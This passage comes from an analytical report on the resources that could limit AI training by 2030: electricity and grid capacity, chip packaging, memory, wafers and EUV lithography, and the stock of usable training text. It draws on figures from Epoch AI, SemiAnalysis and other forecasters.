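These times assume the equipment is available. Mother Jones (2025) reported that GE Vernova, the leading US maker of gas turbines, had roughly a decade's worth of orders. *Out of Thin Air*, a Hyperdimensional essay on electricity policy, says shortages of turbines, transformers and transmission lines are unlikely to end fully within a few years.

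Many developers avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating power on their own sites, or "behind the meter". According to Ostrovsky, xAI brought a 140 MW data centre online in 122 days with natural gas turbines. In Memphis, xAI installed turbines that reportedly lacked pollution controls, and nitrogen dioxide levels in nearby neighbourhoods rose sharply. Patel expected about half of the capacity added towards the end of the decade to be behind the meter, though on-site power almost always costs more than grid power.

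Generating capacity also has to exceed the power that reaches the computers. Patel suggested adding 20% to 30% for losses in transmission, power conversion and cooling. Turbines run at about 90% of their rated output, and PJM, the largest US grid operator, aims for a reserve of about 20%. With all three adjustments, 100 GW of computing equipment would need about 165 GW of generating capacity. Comparing the computers' power demand directly with power plant capacity therefore overstates the ceiling.

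The existing grid is another source of power, because operators build enough capacity for the few hours of highest demand each year and much of it is idle the rest of the time. Mother Jones described a Duke University study that found room for nearly 100 GW of new demand if users cut their consumption by 0.5% a year. Ostrovsky gave 76 GW for a cut of 0.25%. That smaller cut equals about 22 hours a year at full power, so a training run would lose very little compute. But the cuts have to come when the grid needs them, and Ostrovsky remarked that data centres would already be making them if it were easy. eWeek's *AI Data Center Power Demand Is Testing the Grid* notes that flexible use reduces strain on the grid but doesn't remove the need for firm power, which is available at any hour.

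### Price and lead time

How much electricity AI can obtain depends on what buyers will pay and how long they can wait, so a curve describes supply better than a single figure. Within months, a developer can rent or install small generators at a high price. Within a year or two, it can build larger gas plants, solar farms and batteries if the equipment is in stock. Cheaper power from large plants and new transmission lines may take five to ten years.

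AI companies can afford the expensive part of the curve because electricity costs little compared with chips. In 2024 Epoch AI put the price of an H100 at about $30,000, the cost of building enough gas plant capacity to run it at $1,500 to $4,000, and the cost of operating that capacity at about $2,000. At the high end, power adds 20% to the cost of the chip. Epoch AI expected this proportion to reach 40% by 2030, because the price of computation was falling faster than its energy use. Each dollar spent on chips would buy eight times as much computation, with each operation using a quarter of the energy, and so would require twice as much power.

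Patel reached a similar conclusion from rental costs. Efficient gas plants cost about $1,500 per kilowatt, and he thought developers could pay as much as $3,500. If power costs doubled, the cost of running an H100 would rise from $1.40 an hour to about $1.50. The plant prices imply a similar increase, since an extra $2,000 per kilowatt adds $3,400 for each H100, or 8 cents an hour over five years.

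Past construction gives some idea of how much could be built. The United States added a net 250 GW of gas capacity between 2000 and 2010, an average of 25 GW a year. Epoch AI considered large additions affordable, but thought going far beyond 100 GW would take an unprecedented effort. Developers would also need more gas wells, pipelines and workers. Patel's interviewer noted that about 5,000 people worked on OpenAI's 1.2 GW site in Abilene, Texas. At the same ratio, 100 GW would need roughly 400,000 people. For comparison, the United States has about 800,000 electricians.

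### The dispute over whether power binds

Patel argued that scaling power in the United States would be hard but possible. His interviewer said that the three main turbine makers could supply about 60 GW a year, and that Elon Musk had described waits beyond 2030 for one turbine part. Patel replied that developers could switch to less efficient equipment, including converted aircraft engines, ship engines, fuel cells, and solar panels with batteries. His firm was tracking 16 makers of gas-powered generating equipment, which had data-centre orders for hundreds of gigawatts. He also thought that batteries and power plants that run only occasionally could free 20% of the US grid, or about 200 GW, although the regulation would be difficult.

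Epoch AI has moved towards this view. In 2024 it named power as the likely first constraint, and in 2025 it still called power a key constraint when it introduced its data-centre database. That December it published a newsletter arguing that power is "less of a bottleneck than you think", according to *AI energy use*, Epoch AI's guide to its work on the subject. Ostrovsky said US supply would "probably" keep up, since companies that can pay for chips can usually pay for electricity.

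*The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* (McGeady, 2025), published by the Washington research centre CSIS, starts from the premise that electricity is the tightest constraint on expanding US computing. It emphasises "speed-to-power", or how fast a data centre can get electricity. The magazine Works in Progress presents connection as the central problem and treats arguments over gas, nuclear or solar as a distraction. It reports that the grid operator PJM could not buy enough future generating capacity in 2025 to meet projected demand, and that the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, forecasts a shortfall in summer 2028.

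The two sides disagree mostly about how quickly power can be added. Both can accept that AI companies would pay a high price for it, but paying more doesn't cut the time to build a transmission line from ten years to two. Patel's case depends on power sources that bypass the grid, so it also depends on factories delivering the equipment and local authorities permitting it. Orders for hundreds of gigawatts show that buyers are serious, but some may cancel.

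The two sides also use different standards. Patel expected chip production to be the main limit by 2030, in which case power suppliers only need to keep pace with chipmakers. A region's power supply can do that while individual data centres still wait for electricity. The limits on power also depend on location. Fortune (2025) quoted Rui Ma, a specialist on Chinese technology, who toured China's AI centres and found that people there regarded energy supply as a "solved problem".

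Forecasters can reasonably treat power as nearly fixed for a training run in 2027, because the sites that could host it are already under construction. By 2030, there is time to build on-site plants and some new grid capacity. The evidence supports raising the upper end and most of the middle of Epoch AI's 2024 supply estimate, while still allowing some chance of serious delay.

### Operating sites, announcements and queues in late 2026

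The largest AI data centre that Epoch AI tracked in November 2026 was Amazon's New Carlisle site, built for Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts its computing equipment at about 1,037 MW, compared with about 946 MW for xAI's Colossus 2 and 824 MW for OpenAI's site in Abilene. Epoch AI says that about 80% of such estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. With cooling and other overheads at Amazon's usual ratio of 1.2, New Carlisle would have about 1.2 GW in total, so it has already reached the low end of the 2024 campus estimate.

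The high end is still some way off. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the largest under construction, should have 2,263 MW of power for computing by mid-2028, or about 2.7 GW with overheads. The record for power at a single site has been doubling every ten months. At that pace it would reach 5 GW in late 2028, about twice what Fairwater should have, so the pace will slow unless developers build a larger site very quickly. That is possible, because Epoch AI (2025) found that companies can build gigawatt-scale sites in two years or less.

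Announced projects are much larger in total. Uptime Intelligence, a data-centre research firm, found more than 350 public proposals since 2021 for campuses above 100 MW. According to its report *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), the largest are multi-gigawatt AI campuses whose developers intend to generate their own power off the grid. Proposals can take a long time to become usable capacity. In April 2026, Epoch AI projected that the US sites of OpenAI's Stargate programme would exceed 9 GW by 2029, but only 0.3 GW was operating.

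Queues for grid connections give an even less reliable picture of supply. The Texas queue reached about 474 GW in 2026, close to the average output of all US power plants, with a pause in August of that year. British grid applications rose from 41 to 125 GW. A company that wants one data centre may apply in several places and build in whichever can connect it first. Other applicants never secure land, customers or financing. Even serious requests are for electricity that someone else must generate and deliver, so a longer queue can mean a longer wait and less accessible power by a given date.

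An estimator therefore has to weight each project by how far it has progressed. Operating capacity should count almost in full, and sites with equipment on order and construction under way should count for most of their planned capacity. Epoch AI's list of planned data centres includes only projects that have started construction and have a significant chance of completion. The five largest would together have about 9 GW of computing power by 2028.

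Estimates of the largest single run's power may change less than estimates of the industry total. If US AI capacity reached 100 GW in 2030, the 26% share that Epoch AI assumed would give one run 26 GW. Evidence on how leading laboratories obtain and divide their chips suggests a share of 8% to 12%, or 8 to 12 GW. Epoch AI's central figure of 8 GW could still be about right for 2030, because the share it assumed now looks too high, which would offset a total that now looks too low.

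## Chip fabrication: packaging, memory, wafers and lithography

A data centre with enough electricity still needs chips, and chip factories take longer to build than data centres. Patel said a chip factory takes two to three years, whereas Amazon has finished data centres in as little as eight months. A ceiling on chip supply is harder to estimate than one on electricity, because chip production has several stages, each with its own suppliers and spare capacity.

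### Stages of production

An AI chip starts as a wafer, a silicon disc 12 inches across. A factory builds circuits on the wafer layer by layer. For each layer, a lithography machine shines light through a mask, which acts as a stencil, onto a light-sensitive coating. The finest patterns need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines. The manufacturer then cuts the wafer into separate processors, called dies. AI dies are large, so one wafer yields only a few dozen.

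Manufacturers label each generation of their process with a length, such as 5 or 3 nanometres (nm), and a smaller number means a newer generation. Analysts call wafers from these two generations advanced logic, and TSMC makes about 90% of them.

The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacks of ordinary memory chips (DRAM). SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States supply it. In the last stage, advanced packaging, TSMC mounts the dies and memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, a process it calls CoWoS.

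A finished chip needs all three components, so the number of chips is the smallest of three quantities:

- logic wafers × working processors per wafer
- HBM supply ÷ HBM per chip
- packaging wafers × chips per packaging wafer

If there is enough logic for 10 million chips, packaging for 8 million and memory for 6 million, the industry can make only 6 million, and more logic wafers would not raise that number.

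The stages also differ in how AI companies can get more supply. HBM and CoWoS serve almost only AI, so more supply requires new production lines. Advanced logic also goes into phones and PCs, so AI chip designers can get more by outbidding other buyers. The possible gain depends on AI's current share. Taking all the remaining supply would multiply AI's supply by ten if it now uses 10% of the total, but would add only 11% if it uses 90%.

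### The 2024 estimate for a training run

In August 2024, Epoch AI expected packaging and memory, not wafers, to limit chip production. TSMC planned to expand its CoWoS packaging capacity by 60% a year through 2026. SK Hynix expected demand for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to grow 60% a year, probably measured in revenue, and an analyst firm forecast 45% annual growth in HBM production volume. TSMC also forecast that demand for AI servers would grow 50% a year. Epoch AI lowered this to 35% for the number of chips because it expected prices to rise. From these figures, it concluded that production of AI dies would grow 30% to 100% a year until 2030.

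On the study's central path, one developer could use 100 million H100-equivalents for a single training run of 9e29 FLOP. The range was 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents, or 1e29 to 5e30 FLOP. These figures cover only the chips available to one run. The study also gives 100 million as the global supply needed for a smaller run of 2e29 FLOP, so it is easy to mistake the first 100 million for a world total. If one run gets 26% of the world's chips, a run with 100 million implies a world stock of about 385 million.

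Growth so far has been faster than the central path. Steady growth from roughly 2.3 million H100-equivalents in early 2024 to 385 million by 2030 would have given 10 to 13 million at the end of 2025, but Epoch AI counted 20 million. Industry reports collected by Epoch AI put CoWoS packaging capacity at 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025, with 90,000 to 110,000 expected at the end of 2026. The midpoints imply growth of about 90% a year over the three years, near the top of the 2024 range. But growth is slowing, from 159% in 2024 to 87% in 2025 and an expected 43% in 2026.

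The upper bound of 1e30 to 2e31 FLOP assumes that AI chips take all of TSMC's capacity at 5 nm and below. Epoch AI estimated this capacity at 100,000 to 330,000 wafers a month, growing 5% to 20% a year, for a total of 10 to 37 million wafers by 2030. In its main estimate, about 20% of these wafers go to data-centre processors. Moving from 20% to 100% is a fivefold gain, and the centres of the two ranges differ by a factor of about six, both less than the order of magnitude that Epoch AI described as possible. The upper bound spans a 20-fold range, compared with 50-fold for the main estimate, because it leaves out the uncertain growth of packaging and memory.

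Wafer production has since grown much faster than 20% a year. Epoch AI estimated from TSMC's revenue that the company shipped about 2.2 million wafers at 3 and 5 nm in 2024 and 3.4 million in 2025, a rise of 53%. This method assumes fixed wafer prices, so it would count a price rise as extra wafers. Some of the increase also probably came from machines that had been idle. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a study for the AI Futures Project, cited reports that these production lines sometimes ran at only 70% of capacity. Moving to full use would raise output by 43% without new equipment.

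The range of 10 to 37 million wafers can still hold. If output stayed at its 2025 level, TSMC would make about 23 million wafers from 2024 to 2030. If output grew 20% a year from that level, the total would be just under 37 million, so only faster growth would exceed the upper bound.

### Who used the components in 2025

Later component figures support the view that packaging and memory were the limits at first. Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity in 2025 and more than 90% of its HBM, measured by value, but only about 12% of advanced logic. With all the remaining logic, these companies would have had about eight times as many wafers, but almost no packaging or memory for the extra ones.

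Epoch AI compared the wafers, memory and packaging that the four companies' chips required with the total supply of each. It estimated how many chips of each type the companies had sold, added the chips in Nvidia's and AMD's inventories, and multiplied by the amount of each component in a chip. To find the supply of logic wafers, it divided TSMC's revenue from each process by an estimated wafer price, such as $17,000 to $22,000 at 3 nm. It took the supply of memory from Micron's figures for the HBM market, which were $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025.

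Companies don't report how many AI chips they sell, so Epoch AI inferred the numbers from revenue and assumed prices. It also left out Google's and Amazon's inventories, which probably makes the shares slightly too low. These errors are small compared with the gap between 12% and 90%.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) gives similar figures. It puts the four companies' share at about 11% of logic and, after TSMC expanded its packaging lines, 80% to 85% of CoWoS. Memory remained scarce, and the four companies used nearly all HBM in the second half of 2025. Their total spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase.

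Newer chips also carry more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 GB of HBM, compared with 141 GB for the earlier H200, so the same HBM supply is enough for only about half as many B300s. Each B300 does more work, but a forecaster who assumes fixed memory per chip would overestimate how many chips a projected HBM supply can support.

### The shortages of 3 nm wafers and memory

By early 2026, advanced logic had become scarce as well. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), an analysis from Patel's firm SemiAnalysis, described TSMC's 3 nm capacity as one of the biggest constraints on AI computing. The main AI chip families, including Nvidia's Rubin, Google's TPU v7 and Amazon's Trainium3, were all moving to 3 nm in the same period. The analysis projected that AI would take just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026 and 86% in 2027.

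These shares are far above Epoch AI's 12% partly because Epoch AI counted only AI processors and compared them with all 3 and 5 nm wafers combined. Chiam and colleagues also counted networking chips and the ordinary processors in AI servers, and compared the total with 3 nm wafers alone. AI companies now have little to gain by outbidding other buyers for 3 nm wafers, because once AI has 86% of the output, taking the rest would increase its supply by only 16%.

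Dean's forecast shows how the shortage could surprise analysts. In April 2025 he considered wafers very unlikely to limit AI chip production over the next three years. AI chips had used at most 3% of 3 and 5 nm output in 2023, and he calculated that even if their production doubled every year, they would need no more than about 40% of it by 2027. Their 12% share in 2025 was consistent with that path. But he had treated 3 and 5 nm capacity as one pool, and AI chip designers all wanted 3 nm.

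TSMC can't add 3 nm capacity quickly because it has run out of cleanroom space, the dust-free factory floor where the equipment stands. It has to build more before it can install machines. TSMC's capital spending did not exceed its earlier peak until 2025, even though the AI boom began in late 2022. Chiam and colleagues expected the company to remain unable to meet demand for another two years, until about early 2028. According to Patel, when Google asked for more chips, TSMC replied that it was sold out and could offer perhaps 5% to 10% more for 2026.

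Some capacity could come from phone makers, who were due to receive about 437,000 3 nm wafers in 2026. SemiAnalysis estimates that moving a quarter of those to AI would let TSMC make about 0.7 million more Rubin processors or 1.5 million more of Google's TPUs. At Patel's figure of 55,000 such wafers per gigawatt, a quarter of the phone wafers would supply about 2 GW of Rubin chips, about a tenth of the 20 GW he expected companies to add in America that year.

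Memory has a similar problem. HBM takes about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM, and the next version, HBM4, could take nearly four times as much. Chiam and colleagues estimated that a 25% fall in sales of phones, PCs and other consumer devices would free as many bits of DRAM as 80% of the year's HBM demand. Making HBM on the same wafers would yield only a third as many bits, or about 27% of that demand. Their main forecast was a smaller fall in sales, of 10% to 15%. Ordinary DRAM had also become about as profitable as HBM, so HBM buyers would probably have to pay more to get manufacturers to switch.

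Epoch AI reported that all three HBM suppliers had effectively sold out and that the shortage was expected to last through 2027. Customers had reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines, including the EUV machines. The expected end of the shortage has moved before, since in August 2024 suppliers had sold nearly all their HBM until 2026.

Packaging had become easier to obtain by March 2026. Nvidia had sent some packaging work to Amkor, and Intel offered an alternative to CoWoS. SemiAnalysis said that TSMC was planning its packaging capacity around the number of 3 nm wafers it could make, since any extra packaging lines would sit idle. The slower CoWoS growth expected for 2026 may therefore result from the wafer shortage, in which case a forecaster who extrapolated it as a separate limit would be counting the same shortage twice.

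### The EUV calculation

New cleanrooms can relieve the shortage at 3 nm only if TSMC has lithography machines to put in them. In the March 2026 interview, Patel argued that ASML's output of EUV machines would become the main limit on AI computing by 2028 or 2029. His calculation starts with the wafers needed to fill one gigawatt of data-centre capacity with Nvidia's Rubin chips: about 55,000 at 3 nm, 6,000 at 5 nm and 170,000 of DRAM.

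A 3 nm wafer has about 70 layers of lithography, and 20 of them need EUV light, so the wafer passes through an EUV machine 20 times.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| 3 nm wafers: 55,000 × 20 passes | 1.1 million passes |
| Total with 5 nm and DRAM wafers | 2 million passes per GW |
| One machine for a year: 75 wafers an hour × 8,760 hours × 90% uptime | 591,000 passes |
| Machines needed to make 1 GW of chips in a year | 3.4, which Patel rounds to 3.5 |
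| EUV machines in use by about 2030 | 700 |
| Chips per year if every machine works for AI | 200 GW |

The 5 nm and DRAM wafers account for the remaining 0.9 million passes. Most of these must be for memory, which implies about five passes per DRAM wafer.

Patel reached 700 machines by adding future production to the existing stock. Chipmakers already had 250 to 300 machines. ASML could make about 70 in 2026 and 80 in 2027, rising to around 100 a year by 2030. If production increases steadily, that adds about 430 machines in five years, for a total of 680 to 730.

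ASML's production grows slowly because its machines are among the most complex products in the world. To make EUV light, a laser strikes each falling droplet of tin three times. Around 18 nearly perfect mirrors then direct the light. The German company Carl Zeiss makes these mirrors in small numbers with specialised staff. ASML assembles each machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer and spends months reassembling it. Patel also attributed the slow growth to caution among suppliers, many of whom had lived through earlier booms and busts and did not believe forecasts of 200 GW of AI chips a year.

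Time limits the supply of lithography machines more than money does. The 3.5 machines needed to make the chips for a gigawatt data centre cost about $1.2 billion, while the finished data centre costs about $50 billion. AI companies could easily pay ASML more, but that would not quickly train more optical workers or expand the supplier network.

An annual output of 200 GW would cover any one company's plans, but not all of them combined. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted to add a gigawatt a week by 2030, or 52 GW a year, about a quarter of that output. Patel thought Anthropic and Google would want similar amounts, and Elon Musk was aiming for 100 GW a year in space. Together these plans come to more than 250 GW a year, not counting the chips needed for phones.

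Patel's interviewer asked whether manufacturers could avoid the limit by making AI chips on older 7 nm lines, which can work without EUV, and suggested that this might supply another 50 to 100 GW. Patel thought it could happen if demand became extreme, but he expected the chips to perform much worse than their raw speed implied. Large models run on many chips at once, and data moves far more slowly between chips than within one. In one comparison of running models, Nvidia's Blackwell chips performed about 20 times as well as the previous generation, although their raw speed was only two or three times as high and both were made with the same generation of manufacturing process. Newer designs could bring some, but not all, of these gains to 7 nm chips.

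### From annual output to a cumulative total

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* (2026), part of a scenario about Europe's future with AI, used Patel's figures to check its own forecast. It assumed about 700 EUV machines by 2031 and calculated that they could produce 780 to 870 GW of AI chips from 2026 onwards. This is higher than Patel's 200 GW because it adds up several years of output from a growing number of machines, while his figure is for a single year with 700 machines.

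A simple reconstruction gives the same result. If the number of machines rises linearly from 275 at the start of 2026 to 700 at the end of 2031, the average is about 490, which gives 2,925 machine-years over six years. At 3.5 machine-years per gigawatt, that is about 840 GW. Multiplying 200 GW by six years would give 1,200 GW, which is too high because it counts all 700 machines from the start, when most of them do not exist yet.

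Europe 2031 then halved the total, to 390 to 430 GW, because some EUV machines make chips for other uses and because shortages of HBM or packaging could hold back production even when lithography machines are available. The 50% is a round assumption, not an estimate from evidence. Europe 2031 forecasts 373 GW of AI computing worldwide in 2031, just below the halved range.

That comparison makes the margin look narrower than it is. The forecast of 373 GW is a stock that includes the roughly 30 GW that existed at the start of 2026, whereas the 390 to 430 GW counts only new production. The forecast requires 343 GW of new chips if none of the old ones retire and 373 GW if they all do, which is about 41% to 45% of what the EUV machines could make in the reconstruction above.

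The annual figures are also compatible. Europe 2031 forecast that growth would slow to 1.25 times a year by 2031, which would mean adding about 75 GW that year. If AI gets half of Patel's annual ceiling, its own ceiling is 100 GW. This agreement does not independently support the forecast, however, because a different assumption about AI's share could put the ceiling above or below it.

### Changing the assumptions

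The table shows how much the ceiling changes when one assumption changes. The first row uses 3.5 machines per gigawatt, 75 wafers an hour and half of all EUV capacity going to AI. The cumulative column uses the 2,925 machine-years from the reconstruction.

| Assumption | AI chips per year with 700 machines | Total from 2026 to 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 GW | 420 GW |
| 2.5 machines per GW | 140 GW | 585 GW |
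| 5 machines per GW | 70 GW | 290 GW |
| 100 wafers an hour | 133 GW | 560 GW |
| AI gets 25% | 50 GW | 210 GW |
| AI gets 75% | 150 GW | 630 GW |

Europe 2031's forecast could not be met if a gigawatt needed 5 machines or if AI got only a quarter of the machines' capacity. If AI got half the capacity, the forecast could be met only if a gigawatt needed no more than about 4.3 machines.

The number of machines per gigawatt depends on the chip, and Patel's figure is for one generation, Rubin. Epoch AI's component figures suggest that earlier chips needed less logic. The four large designers used about 400,000 advanced wafers in 2025. If the world's AI capacity grew 2.2 times that year to reach 30 GW, it rose by about 16 GW, so each gigawatt took roughly 25,000 wafers, compared with Patel's total of 61,000 for Rubin. His count is probably higher partly because it includes the networking chips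 and ordinary processors that Epoch AI left out. Halving the logic in Patel's calculation would reduce the requirement to about 2.5 machines per gigawatt.

Memory could instead raise the requirement. Chiam and colleagues expected Rubin Ultra, a later version of Rubin, to carry about four times as much HBM per processor, although each processor will also use more power. If the number of passes for memory per gigawatt doubled, the requirement would rise to almost 5 machines.

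Throughput will probably improve. Patel said he was ignoring such gains for simplicity, and that the capabilities of EUV machines had more than doubled over time. ASML was working to raise the power of its light source from 500 to 1,000 watts, which would allow faster exposure. However, many machines in use in 2030 will be old, some from around 2020, and owners can only partly upgrade them. The row for 100 wafers an hour assumes that every machine runs at that speed from 2026, so it overstates the likely benefit.

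AI's share of the machines is the hardest of these quantities to predict. Phone and PC makers have already lost 3 nm capacity to AI, and AI companies can pay more. But TSMC doesn't sell purely to the highest bidder. Patel said TSMC preferred to give Amazon capacity for ordinary server processors rather than AI chips, because it considered the server processor business steadier. Raising AI's share from 25% to 75% triples the ceiling, a larger change than any other in the table.

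The calculation also assumes that chipmakers have cleanroom space ready for every machine ASML delivers. The shortage of cleanroom space will probably keep production below the EUV ceiling until about 2028, so the ceiling is more useful for the end of the decade than for the next two years.

### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

Europe 2031 based its forecast on work by the AI Futures Project, the research nonprofit that published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. Dean's study, which accompanied that scenario, projected that the world's AI computing power would grow by a factor of 2.25 each year and reach 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. The growth would come from chips performing 1.35 times as much computation per unit of area each year and manufacturers producing 1.65 times as much chip area. Dean expected packaging and HBM capacity to double every year, but lowered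 the growth factor to 1.65 because newer components are harder to make.

So far the forecast has been close on computing power but too low on electricity. Dean projected 18 million H100-equivalents and 15 GW for the end of 2025. Epoch AI later estimated about 20 million and 30 GW, so each H100-equivalent needed about 1,500 watts instead of the 750 he expected. Europe 2031 reports a similar mismatch for China, which has about 11% of the world's AI computing measured in gigawatts but only about 5% in H100-equivalents, because Chinese chips use more power for the same work.

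According to Europe 2031, the AI Futures Project's 2025 forecast reached 435 GW by 2030. That is hard to reconcile with Dean's projection. He projects that AI capacity will rise by 33 GW in 2027, to 62 GW, and expects wafer shortages to then slow annual production growth from a factor of 1.65 to about 1.25. If yearly additions grew by a factor of 1.25 after 2027, the total in 2030 would be only about 220 GW. Even with a factor of 1.65, it would be about 350 GW.

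The AI Futures Project later lowered its forecast to 300 GW by 2030, about 30% less than before, according to an earlier draft of the Europe 2031 forecast. Europe 2031 fitted an S-shaped growth curve to the project's projections and extended it by one year to get its figure of 373 GW for 2031. The published version omits the 300 GW figure and says only that growth will be slower than the project predicted in 2025, in line with the project's forthcoming work, mainly because of EUV lithography.

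The draft expected the new projections to appear with a scenario called *AI 2030*. The project instead published *AI 2040: Plan A* on 9 July 2026, according to *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Qubit. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) revised the project's forecasts of when AI will automate coding, which is a separate question from how many chips the world can make. The 300 GW figure is therefore second-hand and deserves less weight than a forecast published with its assumptions.

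Even so, the 300 GW figure can be compared with Epoch AI's chip estimate of August 2024. If the power needed for each H100-equivalent falls from 1,500 watts in line with the long-term efficiency trend, it will be about 440 watts at the end of 2030. At that level, 300 GW would supply about 690 million H100-equivalents, well above the 385 million implied by Epoch AI's central path. But if one run can use only 8% to 12% of the world's chips, as the evidence on leading laboratories suggests, it would have 55 to 82 million. Over 4.2 months at 40% utilisation, those chips would perform 5e29 to 7e29 FLOP, less than the 9e29 that Epoch AI estimated in 2024.

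## Training data: how much usable text and media exists

A training run of 5e29 to 7e29 FLOP, the size that chip supply might allow in 2030, would need 1,300 to 1,500 trillion tokens of data under the rule Epoch AI used. The largest known training datasets in 2024 were about a hundredth of that size. In August 2024, Epoch AI estimated that developers would have the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens by 2030, counting images, video and audio as well as text. That would allow runs of 6e28 to 2e32 FLOP, the widest range for any resource in the study.

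### Counting the text on the web

The calculation starts from 500 trillion tokens of unique text on the indexed web, the part that search engines cover. This figure comes from *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022), an Epoch AI paper rewritten in 2024. To estimate the number of pages in Google's index, the researchers searched for 100 words whose frequency they knew from a large sample of web pages. If a word appears on one page in 1,000 and Google reports 250 million results, the index holds about 250 billion pages. Their median estimate was also about 250 billion, with a 95% interval of 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. Google reports about twice as many results to automated queries as it shows on its website, so the choice of count can double the estimate.

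Dividing 500 trillion tokens by 250 billion pages gives 2,000 tokens a page. However, Villalobos and colleagues sampled 1,000 cleaned web pages and found an average of about 640 tokens a page. At that length, the index would hold only 160 trillion tokens. Cleaning removes menus and other clutter, so part of the 500 trillion is probably text that no developer would want.

The stock could be as low as 100 trillion tokens if developers use only existing collections, such as Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, or as high as 3,000 trillion if they also use private data. To estimate how much text sits on closed platforms, the researchers divided the amount of text on each of a few large sites by that site's share of web traffic. This gave a total of 3,000 trillion tokens using Facebook's figures, 1,370 trillion using Twitter's and 580 trillion using Instagram's. Reddit, a public site included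 as a check, gave only 140 trillion. They used the geometric mean of the four estimates, 760 trillion, and expected it to be accurate only to within an order of magnitude.

Private messages add more than a quadrillion tokens. The researchers seem to have made a mistake in this part of the estimate. They converted an average message of 5.66 words into 4.5 tokens, but at their own rate of 0.8 words per token it would be about 7. Correcting this would raise the message estimate by more than half, but this would matter little in practice because developers are unlikely to train on most private text. Doing so would violate users' privacy, the text is probably of lower quality, and competing companies hold it.

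Epoch AI expected the stock of public text to grow 7% a year, or 50% by 2030, as more people came online. But Google's index has fluctuated over the past decade without growing. Villalobos and colleagues suggested that pages may disappear about as fast as new ones appear, since 2% to 16% of links break each year, or that Google may keep its index at a fixed size. The text that developers can collect may therefore grow more slowly than the text people write.

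### Filtering, repetition and the meaning of "high-quality"

Much web text is advertising, spam or near-duplicate pages, so developers filter it before training. Epoch AI assumed that 20% would be good enough to use and that developers would train on it five times. These adjustments cancel out, so its estimate remains 500 trillion "effective" tokens. The developers of FineWeb, a public dataset, kept about 15% of their web text. Villalobos and colleagues thought that 10% to 40% was usable.

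The range is wide because nobody has a standard measure of quality. In 2022, the researchers counted text as high-quality if it had passed some test of usefulness, such as peer review, scrutiny by Wikipedia's editors or upvotes for web pages. They also looked at what developers were using, which was about half scraped web text and most of the rest books, papers, code and news. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web pages could produce better models than these curated sources, so much of the text excluded in 2022 was good enough to use.

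The boundary also depends on how much data a developer needs. A run that needs 50 trillion tokens can use the best tenth of a 500-trillion-token web. A run that needs 200 trillion must either use the best 40% or train on the best tenth four times. The sensible cut-off is where a new page of poorer text improves the model less than repeating a page of better text, and it moves as training runs grow. It also differs between skills. A developer building a coding assistant may value a small amount of code in a rare programming language more than a large amount of good prose.

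Experiments by Muennighoff and colleagues in 2023 found that models can train on the same text for several passes, called epochs, without significant loss of performance. Villalobos and colleagues reported that developers typically used one to four passes, so Epoch AI's central assumption of five is slightly above normal practice. The study's high-end example uses ten and counts each pass as equal to new data. That probably overstates the benefit, since a model learns less from each additional pass.

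Website owners can reduce the accessible share of the stock by blocking the programs that AI companies use to collect pages, and a growing number were doing so, according to *The AI revolution is running out of data. What can researchers do?* (Jones, 2024). Copyright law may also restrict access, depending on whether courts treat training as fair use. Epoch AI doubted that copyright would greatly reduce the total, because individual authors can rarely prove that a company used their work, and large publishers can sell licences. OpenAI had already signed agreements with The Atlantic, TIME and Vox Media. But books and reputable news are most likely to become unavailable, so the loss in quality could be larger than the loss in tokens.

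### How the estimate changed between 2022 and 2024

The 2022 and 2024 versions of the paper give very different stocks of good text.

| | 2022 version | 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| Text counted | Web text and curated sources in roughly equal parts | Filtered web text, used several times |
| Central estimate | 9 trillion words, or about 11 trillion tokens | 300 trillion tokens |
| Range | 4.6 to 17 trillion words | 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens |
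| Median date of full use | 2024 | 2028 |
| Range of dates | Mid-2023 to late 2025 (90%) | 2026 to 2032 (80%) |

Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, a summary of the 2024 version, attributes the increase to two findings. The success of filtered web text raised the estimated stock of good data fivefold, and experiments with repeating data raised it by another factor of two to five. Multiplying the original figure, which the summary rounds to 10 trillion tokens, by these factors gives 100 to 250 trillion, most of the way to the new central estimate.

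A 30-fold increase in the stock moved the date by only four years because training datasets were growing so fast. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* put their growth at 2.7 times a year, which makes a dataset 30 times as large in about three and a half years. For the same reason, large errors in estimates of the stock cause fairly small errors in the date.

The 2022 forecast was partly right. By 2024 the largest known datasets held 15 trillion tokens, more than its central estimate of all the high-quality text in existence. Developers kept scaling by using text that the forecast had left out. The researchers had recognised this possibility. *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022), a summary of the forecast's first version, put the chance that a lack of data would significantly slow scaling by 2040 at only about 20%, based on a poll of Epoch AI staff.

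The 2022 version also estimated the total stock of text of any quality, at 70 trillion to 70,000 trillion words. Villalobos and colleagues interpreted this thousandfold range in terms of who collects the text. They thought 100 trillion words were very likely available to one company such as Google, and 1,000 trillion to all technology companies together. Reaching 10,000 trillion would take a worldwide effort to record messages, phone calls and video meetings. A ceiling for a single developer should therefore use figures near the low end.

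### Images, video and audio

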